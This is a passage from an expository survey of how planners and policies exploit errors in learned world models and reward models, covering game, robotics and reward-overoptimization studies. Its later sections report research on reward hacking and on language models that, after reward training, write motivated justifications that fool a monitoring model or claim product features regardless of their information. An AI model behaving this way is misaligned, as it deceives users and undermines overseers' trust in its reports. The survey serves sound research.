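A player who moves at random survives for 210 steps in the actual game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures were slightly worse than random.

The large gap at τ = 0.1 arose mainly because the simulation never jumped to the part of the distribution in which monsters shoot. No fireballs appeared whatever the player did, so almost any policy would have scored close to the maximum, and training did not favor controllers that dodged. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of model exploitation, because training had to find the particular movements that made them vanish.

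Raising the temperature helped with both problems. Monsters in the learned game could shoot again, so the controller had to practise dodging. Tricks also became harder to find, probably because a trick that depends on an exact sequence of predicted frames fails when the frames vary. At τ = 1.15, the learned game was harder than the actual one, and the controller survived longer in the actual game than in training.

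Too much randomness made the learned game so hard that the controller learned less. At τ = 1.30 its actual score fell to 753, although its results varied much less from run to run. Scores in the learned game were no help in choosing a temperature, since the two settings with the highest predicted scores had the lowest actual ones. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best setting only by playing the actual game.

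### Planners that check the world at every step

The agent in the fireball game learned its whole policy inside a world model trained only on random play, in runs of up to 2,100 steps. Most current planners look far fewer steps ahead and replan from a new observation at each step. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tested a planner of this kind that might seem especially likely to exploit its model. The planner takes five action sequences proposed by a learned policy and improves each by gradient ascent, using the world model to calculate which small changes to the actions would raise the predicted return most.

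They compared predicted and actual returns on a task in which the agent swings a two-jointed pendulum upright, using three training runs with ten test episodes each. They describe the differences as "quite small" and conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model. The likely reasons they give are the short planning horizon and the replanning at every step, which can make up for some prediction errors. The comparison covers only one task, with a single motor to control, and they warn that the models for other tasks may be less accurate.

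On a harder task in the same paper, running with a simulated dog that has 38 action dimensions, Spieler and Behnke examined TD-MPC2, an existing system that plans three steps ahead and uses a value function to estimate the return after that. Its value estimates were too high early in training and too low at the end. The optimizer's curse would explain the early overestimates but not the later underestimates, and they suspect that more than one mechanism is involved. One candidate is a policy mismatch, because the planner collects the training data but the value function has to predict what the simpler learned policy would achieve.

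They also varied how much the planner searched. More rounds of gradient ascent or a longer horizon improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. They think the worse results may come from errors in the model, especially when the agent plans further ahead than the model's training covered. This is some of the more direct evidence that extra search can do harm when the dynamics are wrong, though the harm was not large and did not occur on every task.

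### Robots trained on generated video

Robotics researchers have returned to training inside learned simulations, on a much larger scale. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Improving one by trial and error on a physical robot is slow and can break things, so several groups train these models in video that another network generates.

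In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such a simulator from a video generator with 5 billion parameters. Given the robot's actions, it generates the frames that should follow. A small image classifier then decides from those frames whether the robot has completed the task, and this decision is the reward. Jiang and colleagues call a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes a *hallucination*. In their example, the generated video shows the gripper picking up an object, but the same actions fail on the real robot.

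They identify two causes. The generator builds each stretch of video on its own earlier frames, so small errors grow. And as the policy improves, its actions become less like those in the generator's training data. In their tests, a standard measure of the visual difference between generated and recorded video rose from 0.047 to 0.091 when video length increased from 128 to 512 frames.

The policies nevertheless improved. Jiang and colleagues gave each method 2,500 runs for each group of tasks in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. The starting policy, trained on one demonstration per task, succeeded 40.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning directly on the 2,500 runs raised this to 44.6%. WMPO, an earlier method that trained a video model on the runs and then practised in it, reached 50.9%, and WoVR reached 69.5%. Practice in a faulty world model thus helped more than training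 directly on the same runs. On the group with the longest tasks, however, WMPO, whose model was less reliable, gained nothing over the starting policy's 13.8%, while WoVR reached 35.8%.

These percentages measure how good the finished policies are, which is separate from the gap between imagined and actual success. *WoVR+* (2026) measured that gap. For two policies on each of three tasks, it compared 120 runs in the learned simulation with 120 on a real robot, starting from the same images. Across the six task-policy pairs, the imagined and real success rates had a correlation of 0.97.

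That correlation is high, but it was measured on policies that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning in the simulation, so they had not been selected for high simulated scores. Correlation is also unaffected by constant errors, so it would be just as high if the simulation overestimated every success rate by ten percentage points.

In another test from the same paper, the experimenters kept only successful runs as training examples, which left 401 of 500 real runs (80%) and 480 of 512 imagined ones (94%). One would expect a higher success rate in imagined runs if the simulation were over-optimistic, although this was not a controlled test. Training on the imagined successes raised the policy's success rate from 71% to 91% when the objects started in fixed positions, but only from about 73% to 77% when the positions varied.

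### How far a learned reward can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the corresponding measurements for rewards, using language models that answer written prompts. To avoid the cost of human judgements, they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this *gold* model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

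They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, much as a planner compares n plans. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far the optimized policy has moved from the original, they use the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence follows directly from n:

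KL = log n − (n−1)/n

Here log is the natural logarithm. The gold score, counted from the starting policy's average, then follows one of two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both, α describes how fast the gold score improves at first and β how strongly further optimization lowers it. Gao and colleagues fitted both to the data. They chose the best-of-n formula with results only up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They note that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting policy, where it gives an infinite slope.

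In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first curve is R = d(1 − 0.25d). The gain is largest at d = 2, where the slope 1 − 0.5d is zero and the KL divergence is 4.

| Responses compared (n) | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

Picking the best of 10 responses brings 83% of the possible gain, and the gain peaks at about n = 150. At a KL divergence of 16, the chosen response is no better than a random one. Under this formula, the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the values of α and β. But KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching that point takes about 24 million responses. In practice, choosing too large an n therefore usually does little harm in best-of-n sampling with a reasonable proxy.

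Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so equal values of KL do not mean equal amounts of optimization. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

#### What moved the curve

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score rose higher before falling. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons left it unchanged.

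The size of the optimized language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters scored higher before optimization than one with 1.2 billion, and gained less from it. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more in this experiment. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and warn that models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately might behave differently.

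Independent normal noise in the proxy would slow the rise in the gold score but not reverse it, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of the answers it was trained on, and keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

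The gold model in this setup is itself a learned reward model with the same general design as the proxies, so the gap between their scores does not reveal errors they share. The setup also misses cases in which human judges prefer a response that only appears to be what they want.

#### How much the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

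√min(log M, K)

Each quantity sets its own ceiling. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward across responses. A policy that stays within the limit K can gain at most σ√(2K), which matches the early rise with √KL that Gao and colleagues measured. The ceiling from the data follows from a simple count. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in the theory they carry no information about any others. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM candidates, and its gain is at most

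σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

In the optimizer's curse, the size of the error is the largest of many normal draws, which grows at this same slow rate. Here, the slow growth limits real improvement.

According to the formula, buying more human judgements helps little, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The formula also suggests that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A stricter limit wastes information in the data, and a looser one risks overoptimization.

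Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 responses. With the smallest proxies, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain for proxies of that size. For the larger proxies trained on clean labels, the tests favoured √log M. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the fits were slightly worse, at 94.7% to 96.3%.

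These findings have two limitations. First, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses that a fixed language model had already written, and did not train any policies against the proxies. Second, the theory treats the reward of each response as independent of every other, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Actual reward models do generalize, and the proxies here had to, because none of the 128 test prompts appeared in their training data, so the experiment supports the formula better than the explanation for it.

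### What the remedies cost

Engineers use much the same remedies against both kinds of error, and each one gives up some real performance to avoid imaginary gains.

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same job from different random starting points. Where the members disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. Spieler and Behnke found that disagreement among five value networks was strongly associated with lower achieved returns on the running dog. The rank correlation across episodes was −0.93 when the agent followed its policy without planning, −0.88 with a planner that samples many action sequences, and −0.80 with their gradient-based planner. Disagreement was less closely related to the size of the value error, with correlations of 0.68, 0.68 and 0.46 in the same order.

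The weaker correlations under planning could mean that search finds errors that the whole ensemble shares. Spieler and Behnke suggest a more favourable explanation, that replanning corrects some mistakes and their planner stays closer to actions in the model's training data.

Reward-model ensembles also have shared errors. Members trained on the same comparisons can all learn to overrate long answers. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the standard deviation of the error by 23%, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it by only 29%. Eisenstein and colleagues reported the same limit in 2023, writing that reward-model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also use more memory and computing time. In TD-MPC2, the five value networks contain about 59% of the parameters.

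*Uncertainty penalties* lower the predicted return wherever the models seem unreliable. In two 2020 methods for learning from recorded data, MOPO subtracts from every imagined reward an amount that grows with the estimated uncertainty, while MOReL ends the imagined run with a large penalty once the models disagree by more than a set amount. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) gives a reason to expect such rules to work. The possible overestimate of the return depends on the worst model error within the region where the planner uses the model. If uncertainty indicates error, an agent can therefore reduce the overestimate by avoiding uncertain regions, without improving the model.

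Penalizing unfamiliar plans also makes the agent avoid ones that would have worked. When Spieler and Behnke added a penalty to TD-MPC2's usual planner, its average score on eight humanoid robot tasks dropped from 761 to 166. Nearly all of the drop came from one task, reaching for a point with the left hand, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. The penalty's formula may be partly responsible. It multiplies the average value estimate by the spread of the estimates, so if all rewards become ten times larger, the penalty becomes a hundred times larger. With BMPC, a related system with more accurate value estimates, the same penalty improved scores on five of the eight tasks but still nearly halved the score for reaching.

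Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, applied a penalty to robot training in generated video. They trained a network to estimate how unreliable a stretch of video is, on a scale from 0 to 1, by comparing generated clips with recordings of what happened. If H is this estimate and R is the ordinary reward, the policy receives

(1 − αH) × R

where α sets the strength of the penalty. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, this raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 63.7%. Their own version of WoVR, without its updates to the world model during training, reached 60.9%. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 before training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

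The best penalty strength was 0.3 for two of the task groups and 1 for the third, where hallucinations were more severe. A penalty that was too strong discarded useful imagined experience, while one that was too weak let the policy learn from false successes. Choosing the strength required results from outside the world model, as did choosing the temperature in the fireball game.

Short rollouts and KL limits both stop the search before it gets too far from what the models have learned. Prediction errors have less time to build up in a short rollout. Jiang and colleagues start some imagined runs from recorded moments close to the decisive part of a task, especially moments where the current policy fails, so that the video model has less to predict beforehand. This requires suitable recordings. Planners with a short horizon also depend more on the value function and can neglect later consequences.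 Spieler and Behnke found that an earlier gradient-based planner, which looked only one step ahead, did worse overall than its own policy without planning.

A KL limit keeps the optimized policy close to the original one. If people compared responses from the original policy, their judgements should be most reliable there. Similarly, a planner's learned dynamics should be more reliable when it stays near the behaviour in its training data. But a KL limit restricts good changes as well as bad ones. In the invented example above, stopping at a KL divergence of 1 gives a gain of 0.75, a quarter less than what was available.

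Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty for KL divergence to the reward had an effect like stopping the training earlier. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why the results do not rank the two errors

| Study | What the policy or planner optimized | Source of the true result | Gap or effect | Remedy |
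|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber | Survival time in a learned game | 100 runs of the actual game | From 1,893 steps too high to 174 too low | More random simulation |
| Spieler and Behnke | Predicted return over a short horizon | Episodes in a physics simulator | "Quite small" on one task | Short horizon, replanning |
| *WoVR+* | Nothing yet, since the test came before reinforcement learning | 120 real-robot runs per task and policy | Correlation of 0.97 | None in this test |
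| Jiang and colleagues | Success in generated video | LIBERO simulator | True success rose from 40.5% to 69.5% | Shorter rollouts, updated world model |
| Chen and colleagues | Success in generated video | LIBERO simulator, 40 real-robot trials | True success rose from 48.7% to 63.7% in LIBERO | Penalty for unreliable video |
| Gao and colleagues | Proxy reward for text | Gold model, 6 billion parameters | True score rises, then falls | Larger proxy, more data, stopping early |
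| Aouad and colleagues | Proxy reward for text | Gold model, 70 billion parameters | Best true gain grows roughly as √log M | KL limit matched to the data |

The gaps are in different units, so an overestimate of 1,893 time steps in a game can't be compared with a gap in standard deviations of a gold reward. The amounts of search are not comparable either. Gao and colleagues increased the optimization gradually and recorded the true score as they went, so they could show where it began to fall. The dynamics experiments mostly vary the world model or the remedy and report how the finished policy performs. A fair comparison would need the same kind of measurement for learned dynamics, with true return plotted against the amount of planning.

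None of these experiments varies both the errors in the dynamics and the errors in the reward within one agent. The experiments by Gao and colleagues have no dynamics to model, because the response that the reward model scores is also the final result. The repair method in *RENEW* addresses only the dynamics. In the fireball game, the two kinds of error are hard to separate because the world model also determines the reward.

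Robots that practise in generated video would be a good place to make the comparison, because their training depends on both a learned world model and a learned success classifier. If the classifier labels a generated video a success but the same actions fail in the LIBERO simulator, either the video shows a success that would not have happened, which is a belief error, or it shows a failure that the classifier mislabelled, which is an objective error. Experimenters could sort the false successes into these two groups during training and see which grows faster. People would have to watch the videos, because the simulator's own test for success uses object positions and generated video contains only pixels.

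## Whether training for reward distorts beliefs as well

In every case so far, the error was in the world model before the planner exploited it. The robot's world model, for example, already contained the route through the wall when the planner chose it. Training for reward might also create new errors by pushing the world model towards predictions that score well, much as people sometimes believe what they want to be true. This can happen only if reward can influence the world model's parameters. Engineers decide whether it can, and the main designs differ considerably in this respect.

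### Designs that keep the pursuit of reward out of the model

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly it is doing. The *gradient* of the loss gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. One can find out whether reward can distort a world model by checking which losses' gradients are used to adjust its parameters.

Dreamer is a family of agents that train a policy on runs imagined by a learned world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the third version, DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025. DreamerV3 has three networks, each with its own loss. The world model learns to reconstruct its inputs and to predict its next internal state, the next reward and whether the run continues. The *critic*, or value function, learns to predict the return.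 Only the *actor*, or policy, learns to make the return high.

Reward enters the world model's loss through the term −log p(r), where p(r) is the probability the model gave to the reward the agent received. This term penalizes overestimates as well as underestimates. For example, if the agent received 0, a confident prediction of 1 raises the loss. Reward therefore influences which features of a scene the model represents, but it does not push the model to predict higher rewards than the agent receives.

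Reward prediction seems to have only a modest influence on the model's representations. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the DreamerV2 paper, tested the effect of stopping one source of gradients from shaping those representations. Removing the gradients from image reconstruction lowered performance on 51 of 55 games and raised it on 3, while removing those from reward prediction lowered it on 22 and raised it on 15.

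Reward also affects the world model indirectly, because the policy collects the model's training data. A DreamerV3 agent that seeks reward spends more time in promising places, so its world model becomes more accurate there than elsewhere. This changes where errors remain, but the loss still doesn't push the model's predictions to be too favourable.

Dreamer 4 separates its parts more strictly while the policy is practising. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from recorded play alone. Its world model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and first learns to predict video. The same transformer then also learns to predict the recorded actions and rewards for a given task. This second phase changes the world model's parameters, but it still trains the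 model to make correct predictions about recordings, and the video loss stays in place. The network's connections also keep information about the task out of the video predictions. Otherwise the model might predict that a tree will fall because the task is to collect wood, whatever the player does.

In the last phase, the policy learns by reinforcement learning on imagined runs. The transformer is frozen, and only the small networks that output actions and values keep learning. Hafner and colleagues mention in a footnote that training the whole transformer at this stage brings small additional benefits. The transformer then also needs the original prediction losses to preserve what it has learned. In that variant, training for reward can change the world model, though the prediction losses counteract this.

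Freezing the model prevents new errors but leaves the old ones for the policy to exploit.

### Models that only have to be right about value

MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays board games and Atari, has a less complete world model than DreamerV2. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* points out that DreamerV2 learns a full model of its environment from images, whereas MuZero's model is learned through value gradients that are specific to one task. MuZero's model therefore doesn't have to represent anything that doesn't affect the score.

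Grimm and colleagues gave a precise form to this idea in 2020, under the name *value equivalence*. In its simplest version, a learned model T̂ is equivalent to the real transitions T for a value function V if, for every state s and action a,

Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sums run over all possible next states s′. The two models must agree on the average value of what comes next, but they may disagree on what it is.

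Suppose a corridor always leads to a room worth 0.5, but a model predicts an even chance of a room worth 0 and a room worth 1, which also averages 0.5. The model puts all its probability on the wrong next states, so its error δ is 1, the largest possible, yet a planner that uses it values the corridor correctly.

This kind of training allows belief errors but doesn't favour optimistic ones, because a model that overstates the average value fails the condition as badly as one that understates it. These errors become a risk when the values change. If the designers find that the reward model overrated the room worth 1 and correct its value to 0, the learned model will value the corridor at 0 instead of 0.5, so a belief error that was harmless under the old objective now misleads the planner. Fixing such an agent's objective may therefore require retraining its beliefs too. This is less of a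 problem for an agent whose model learned to predict everything it sees.

### One objective for the model and the policy

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, deliberately gave reward a direct path into the world model. A more accurate model does not always lead to a better policy, so they trained the model and the policy on the same objective. Leaving out the terms for discounting, the score for an imagined step is

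log r + log(T / T̂)

where r is the reward, T is the real probability of the imagined transition and T̂ is its probability in the learned model. The term log(T / T̂) is negative when the model makes a transition more likely than it really is, so it works as a penalty on unrealistic predictions. Since T is unknown, a classifier that learns to tell recorded transitions from generated ones estimates the ratio.

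A model can raise this score by becoming more realistic or by assigning more probability to rewarding outcomes, and the highest-scoring model is optimistic. If a path x through the environment has real probability P(x) and return R(x), that model gives it a probability proportional to P(x)R(x).

For a single gamble that pays 5 with a probability of 10% and 1 otherwise, the ideal model gives the larger payoff a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. It therefore predicts an average reward of 2.43, but the true average is 1.4. The penalty cancels this excess. The score is log 5 + log(0.10/0.357) for the larger payoff and log 1 + log(0.90/0.643) for the smaller one, and both equal log 1.4. More generally, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a policy's score never exceeds the logarithm of its true expected return, whatever the model predicts. The agent can thus hold false beliefs about the world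 without overrating its policy, as long as the classifier is perfect.

The optimism appeared in their experiments on a ten-by-ten grid. The actual noise pushed the agent towards each neighbouring square with equal probability, but the learned model had it pushing the agent towards the goal. The agent nevertheless solved the real task faster than one that learned from the correct dynamics, probably because the optimistic model led it to the goal sooner during training.

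In another grid, the model had to make the same predictions for all the squares in each three-by-three block, so it could not represent the obstacles properly. The agent reached the goal with the penalty, but without it the agent tried to go through a wall and never got there.

On larger robot-control tasks, the penalty was harmful because it also discouraged exploration. Eysenbach and colleagues kept it in the model's training but removed it from the policy's reward, so their theorem no longer applied. The learned dynamics became visibly optimistic. In one task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it. In another, a running robot was more likely to stay upright after tripping in the model than in reality.

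Both environments are deterministic, so in theory the ideal model predicts them exactly, because reweighting the possible outcomes changes nothing when there is only one. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the distortion to the network's limited capacity, which makes deterministic outcomes look uncertain.

The policies still did about as well as those of MBPO, a standard method that trains its model for accuracy, on three locomotion tasks, and better on four manipulation tasks. On a drawer-opening task, MBPO's value estimates became very large, which suggests that its policy was exploiting the model. Joint training produced more accurate estimates. On that task, the model trained partly for reward seems to have had fewer exploitable errors than the model trained purely for accuracy.

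### Planning as a question about success

Similar optimism can arise even when the world model is perfect. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains a method that treats planning as a problem in probability. Instead of asking which actions lead to the most reward, it asks which actions the agent probably took, given that it succeeded. Each step counts as a success with a probability proportional to exp(reward). Given success at every step, the probability of a path x is then proportional to

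P(x) · exp(R(x))

where R(x) is the path's total reward.

In a deterministic environment, conditioning on success simply favours action sequences with high rewards. If chance plays a part, it also changes the probabilities of chance events. For example, people who became rich overnight are far more likely than others to have won a lottery, but that does not make a lottery ticket a good investment.

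Suppose an action brings a reward of 5 with a probability of 10% and otherwise brings 0. The weight of the good outcome is 0.10 × e⁵, or 14.84, and that of the bad outcome is 0.90 × e⁰, or 0.90. Given success, the probability of the good outcome is therefore 14.84/15.74, or about 94%. (As e⁵ is greater than 1, it cannot itself be a probability, but subtracting 5 from both rewards solves this and leaves the answer unchanged.)

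A planner that works this way values an action at

r + log E[exp V(s′)]

where E is the average over the next states s′. For the gamble, this gives log 15.74, or 2.76, although the average reward is only 0.5. The planner would therefore give up a certain reward of 2 to take the gamble. Levine describes the underlying mistake as an assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics as well as its own actions.

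The standard fix lets the calculation adjust the probabilities of the agent's actions to favour success, but not the world model's probabilities for the next states. The value of an action is then r + E[V(s′)], so the gamble is worth 0.5 and the planner takes the certain 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same correction and calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference.

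The distortion came from how the planner used the agent's stored beliefs. The beliefs themselves were not distorted, since the world model gave the good outcome a probability of 10% throughout. More accurate dynamics would not have removed the distortion.

This also explains why *Mismatched No More* takes the logarithm of the reward. VMBPO, an earlier method for joint training, omits the logarithm and so weights outcomes by the exponential of the reward, as in Levine's example. Eysenbach and colleagues compared the two methods in an environment where one state gave slightly more reward than another, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. The agent trained with VMBPO headed for the windy state and collected less reward, while the agent trained with the logarithm chose the state that was better on average.

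### When distorted beliefs have a cost

Economists have used the same mathematics to describe people. In *Wishful Thinking*, Caplin and Leahy (2019) assume that people enjoy or dread future outcomes in advance, so that a pleasant belief has some value in itself. A person chooses beliefs Q to maximize

Σ Q(ω)u(ω) − (1/θ) Σ Q(ω) log(Q(ω)/P(ω))

where ω is an outcome, u(ω) is its utility and P(ω) is the probability that an objective observer would give it. The first sum is the pleasure of anticipation. The other sum is the KL divergence between the chosen beliefs and the objective ones, and it represents the difficulty of believing something that the evidence contradicts. The higher θ is, the more easily beliefs bend. The best beliefs are proportional to P(ω) · exp(θu(ω)), which for θ = 1 is exactly the formula for planning as inference. Applied to the gamble above, it gives the following beliefs:

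| θ | Believed chance of the reward of 5 | Believed average reward |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.07% | 0.004 |
| 0 (objective) | 10% | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 94% | 4.7 |

Negative values of θ describe *robust control*, in which a decision-maker who distrusts the model deliberately plans as if bad outcomes were more likely than the model predicts. Engineers add uncertainty penalties to world models for a similar purpose.

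Caplin and Leahy illustrate the effect on decisions with a chore that costs 1 if done today. Someone who delays has an even chance of being free tomorrow, when the chore would cost 0.5, or being busy and having to do it the day after at a cost of 2. The true expected cost of delay is 1.25, so an objective person acts today. With θ = 1, a wishful thinker believes the chance of being free is 82% rather than 50%, expects a cost of only 0.77, and delays. Adding the cost of distorting the belief, about 0.22, brings the total to 0.99, so delaying still seems slightly better than acting today.

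Wishful thinking also has limits in this model. If an event's objective probability is zero, the agent still believes it is impossible, and if an event is nearly certain, the agent's belief in it has little room to rise. The distortion is greatest when the outcome is uncertain and the stakes are high. If the robot's evidence ruled out a route through the wall, wishful thinking could not make the robot believe in one, but it could make the robot overestimate the chance of a gap it had never checked.

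An ordinary planning agent gains nothing from wishful beliefs, because its return depends on what actually happens. A false prediction may also lead it to a bad decision. Wishful thinking requires a reward for the prediction itself. In Caplin and Leahy's model, that reward is the pleasure people take in anticipating good outcomes. In *Mismatched No More*, it comes from the shared objective, which scores the world model on imagined returns.

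Caplin and Leahy also show that a person with distorted beliefs makes the same choices as someone with accurate beliefs and a distorted utility function. Telling the two apart requires data on beliefs as well as on choices.

### Reasons and claims in language models

A large language model has no separate world model that could be kept out of training for reward. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the same parameters that encode the model's knowledge. Training for reward can therefore change the model's beliefs, which raises the question of whether it distorts them in practice.

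In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) looked for motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion fixed in advance. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, to reason in writing before it answered. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In four others, they rewarded a preference, such as recommending an immediate payoff over a larger, later one. Each training set had between 230 and 238 examples. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses per example and learned from the best and the worst. They then tested the model by instructing it to follow principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

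As training went on, the models followed these principles less and wrote more strained justifications for ignoring them. One model, instructed to choose the greatest long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payoff and wrote, "I may not even need it in a year". Models trained to favour safe options and models trained to favour risky ones both did this, so their reasons depended on what was rewarded rather than on the merits of the options. The justifications also led a small monitoring model to approve some answers that it rejected without the reasoning.

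Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). On 50 examples that one of the researchers also rated, the scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once and reported no error bars.

Their results show that training for reward can distort a model's written reasoning, but the experiments did not measure belief. They point out that a model might sincerely believe its distorted reasoning, or might write reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer. Many of the questions were also about what to recommend, where there is no plain fact to be wrong about. Language models do not simply pick up motivated reasoning from human writing. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on models with no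 assigned persona, and found that the models did not appear to reproduce the human pattern.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure belief. They simulated a shop where an assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a certain feature. The customer sees only the price, while the assistant may have information that the feature is present, information that it is absent, or no information about it. The researchers compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, using 1,200 scenarios for each condition.

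| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability of the first token of its answer. Their *Bullshit Index* is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims, so it approaches 1 when the claims are unrelated to the beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. They conclude that the model had mostly stopped basing its claims on its beliefs, and that the beliefs themselves had not become less accurate.

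The table gives some support to this conclusion. After RLHF, the model still claimed the feature less often when it had information that the feature was absent than when it had none, so the information still affected its answers. The index is weaker evidence because, like the correlation in *WoVR+*, it cannot detect a constant error, such as an equal rise in every belief. The correlation can also fall just because nearly all claims have become positive. If the difference in average belief between positive and negative claims and the overall spread of beliefs both stay the same, the correlation falls by 40% when positive claims increase from 50% to 90%.

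### What a probe can show about belief

Training may have changed a model's multiple-choice answers along with the rest of its output, so researchers also use *probes*, small classifiers meant to predict from a network's internal activity whether a statement is true.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Some of these models had come to give the same verdict on every question. A probe fitted before this training and not adjusted since could still read the correct answer from the models' internal activity. This is the clearest evidence here that training for reward can ruin what a model says while leaving information about the truth intact.

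A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the information or may now encode it differently. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a 2026 study by Nabi in which a probe refitted after reinforcement learning was as accurate as before, but its direction had rotated, so an old probe could miss information that was still there. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) addressed this ambiguity by fitting a separate reading tool to each fine-tuned model. The results did not change, which makes it less likely that a change in encoding produced them.

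A successful probe can show that information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it to choose an answer. A refitted probe may learn to combine clues that the model never combines.

Training can change a model's internal beliefs to some degree, at least when it teaches false statements directly. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B to assert false facts. The trained model gave the false answer for every fact, but how strongly it still preferred the truth internally varied from fact to fact. Models that kept more of this preference also showed more misaligned behaviour. But these models learned from examples of the false statements, so the experiment does not show that reward alone would have the same effect.

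Behavioural tests can add to the evidence from probes. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) checks whether an implanted belief affects related tasks and whether it survives self-criticism and multi-turn debate. A belief that passes these tests affects more than the model's answers to direct questions, although a model might also pass them because it was rewarded for consistency.

Most of these methods would miss the distortion that the theory of wishful thinking predicts. Suppose a model gives true statements a probability of 70% and false ones 30% before training, then gives true statements 90% and false ones 60% afterwards. A test of whether true statements still score higher than false ones would not detect the problem, although the model now considers the false statements more likely than not. To detect such a shift, researchers would have to compare the model's probabilities with how often the statements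 are true, separately for statements that the reward favours and those it does not.

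## Whether an agent would avoid exploiting its own errors

An agent that could recognise its own mistakes might avoid plans that depend on them, whether the mistakes came from poor data or from training for reward. But it would need a standard for judging such a plan a mistake. The agent's own objective is enough when the error is in the world model. If the robot in the earlier example tries the 3-step route through the solid wall, it never reaches the goal, so it fails by its own reward model. The plan to reach the painted picture of the goal exploits an error in the reward model itself, so it succeeds by that model and fails only by the designers' standard.

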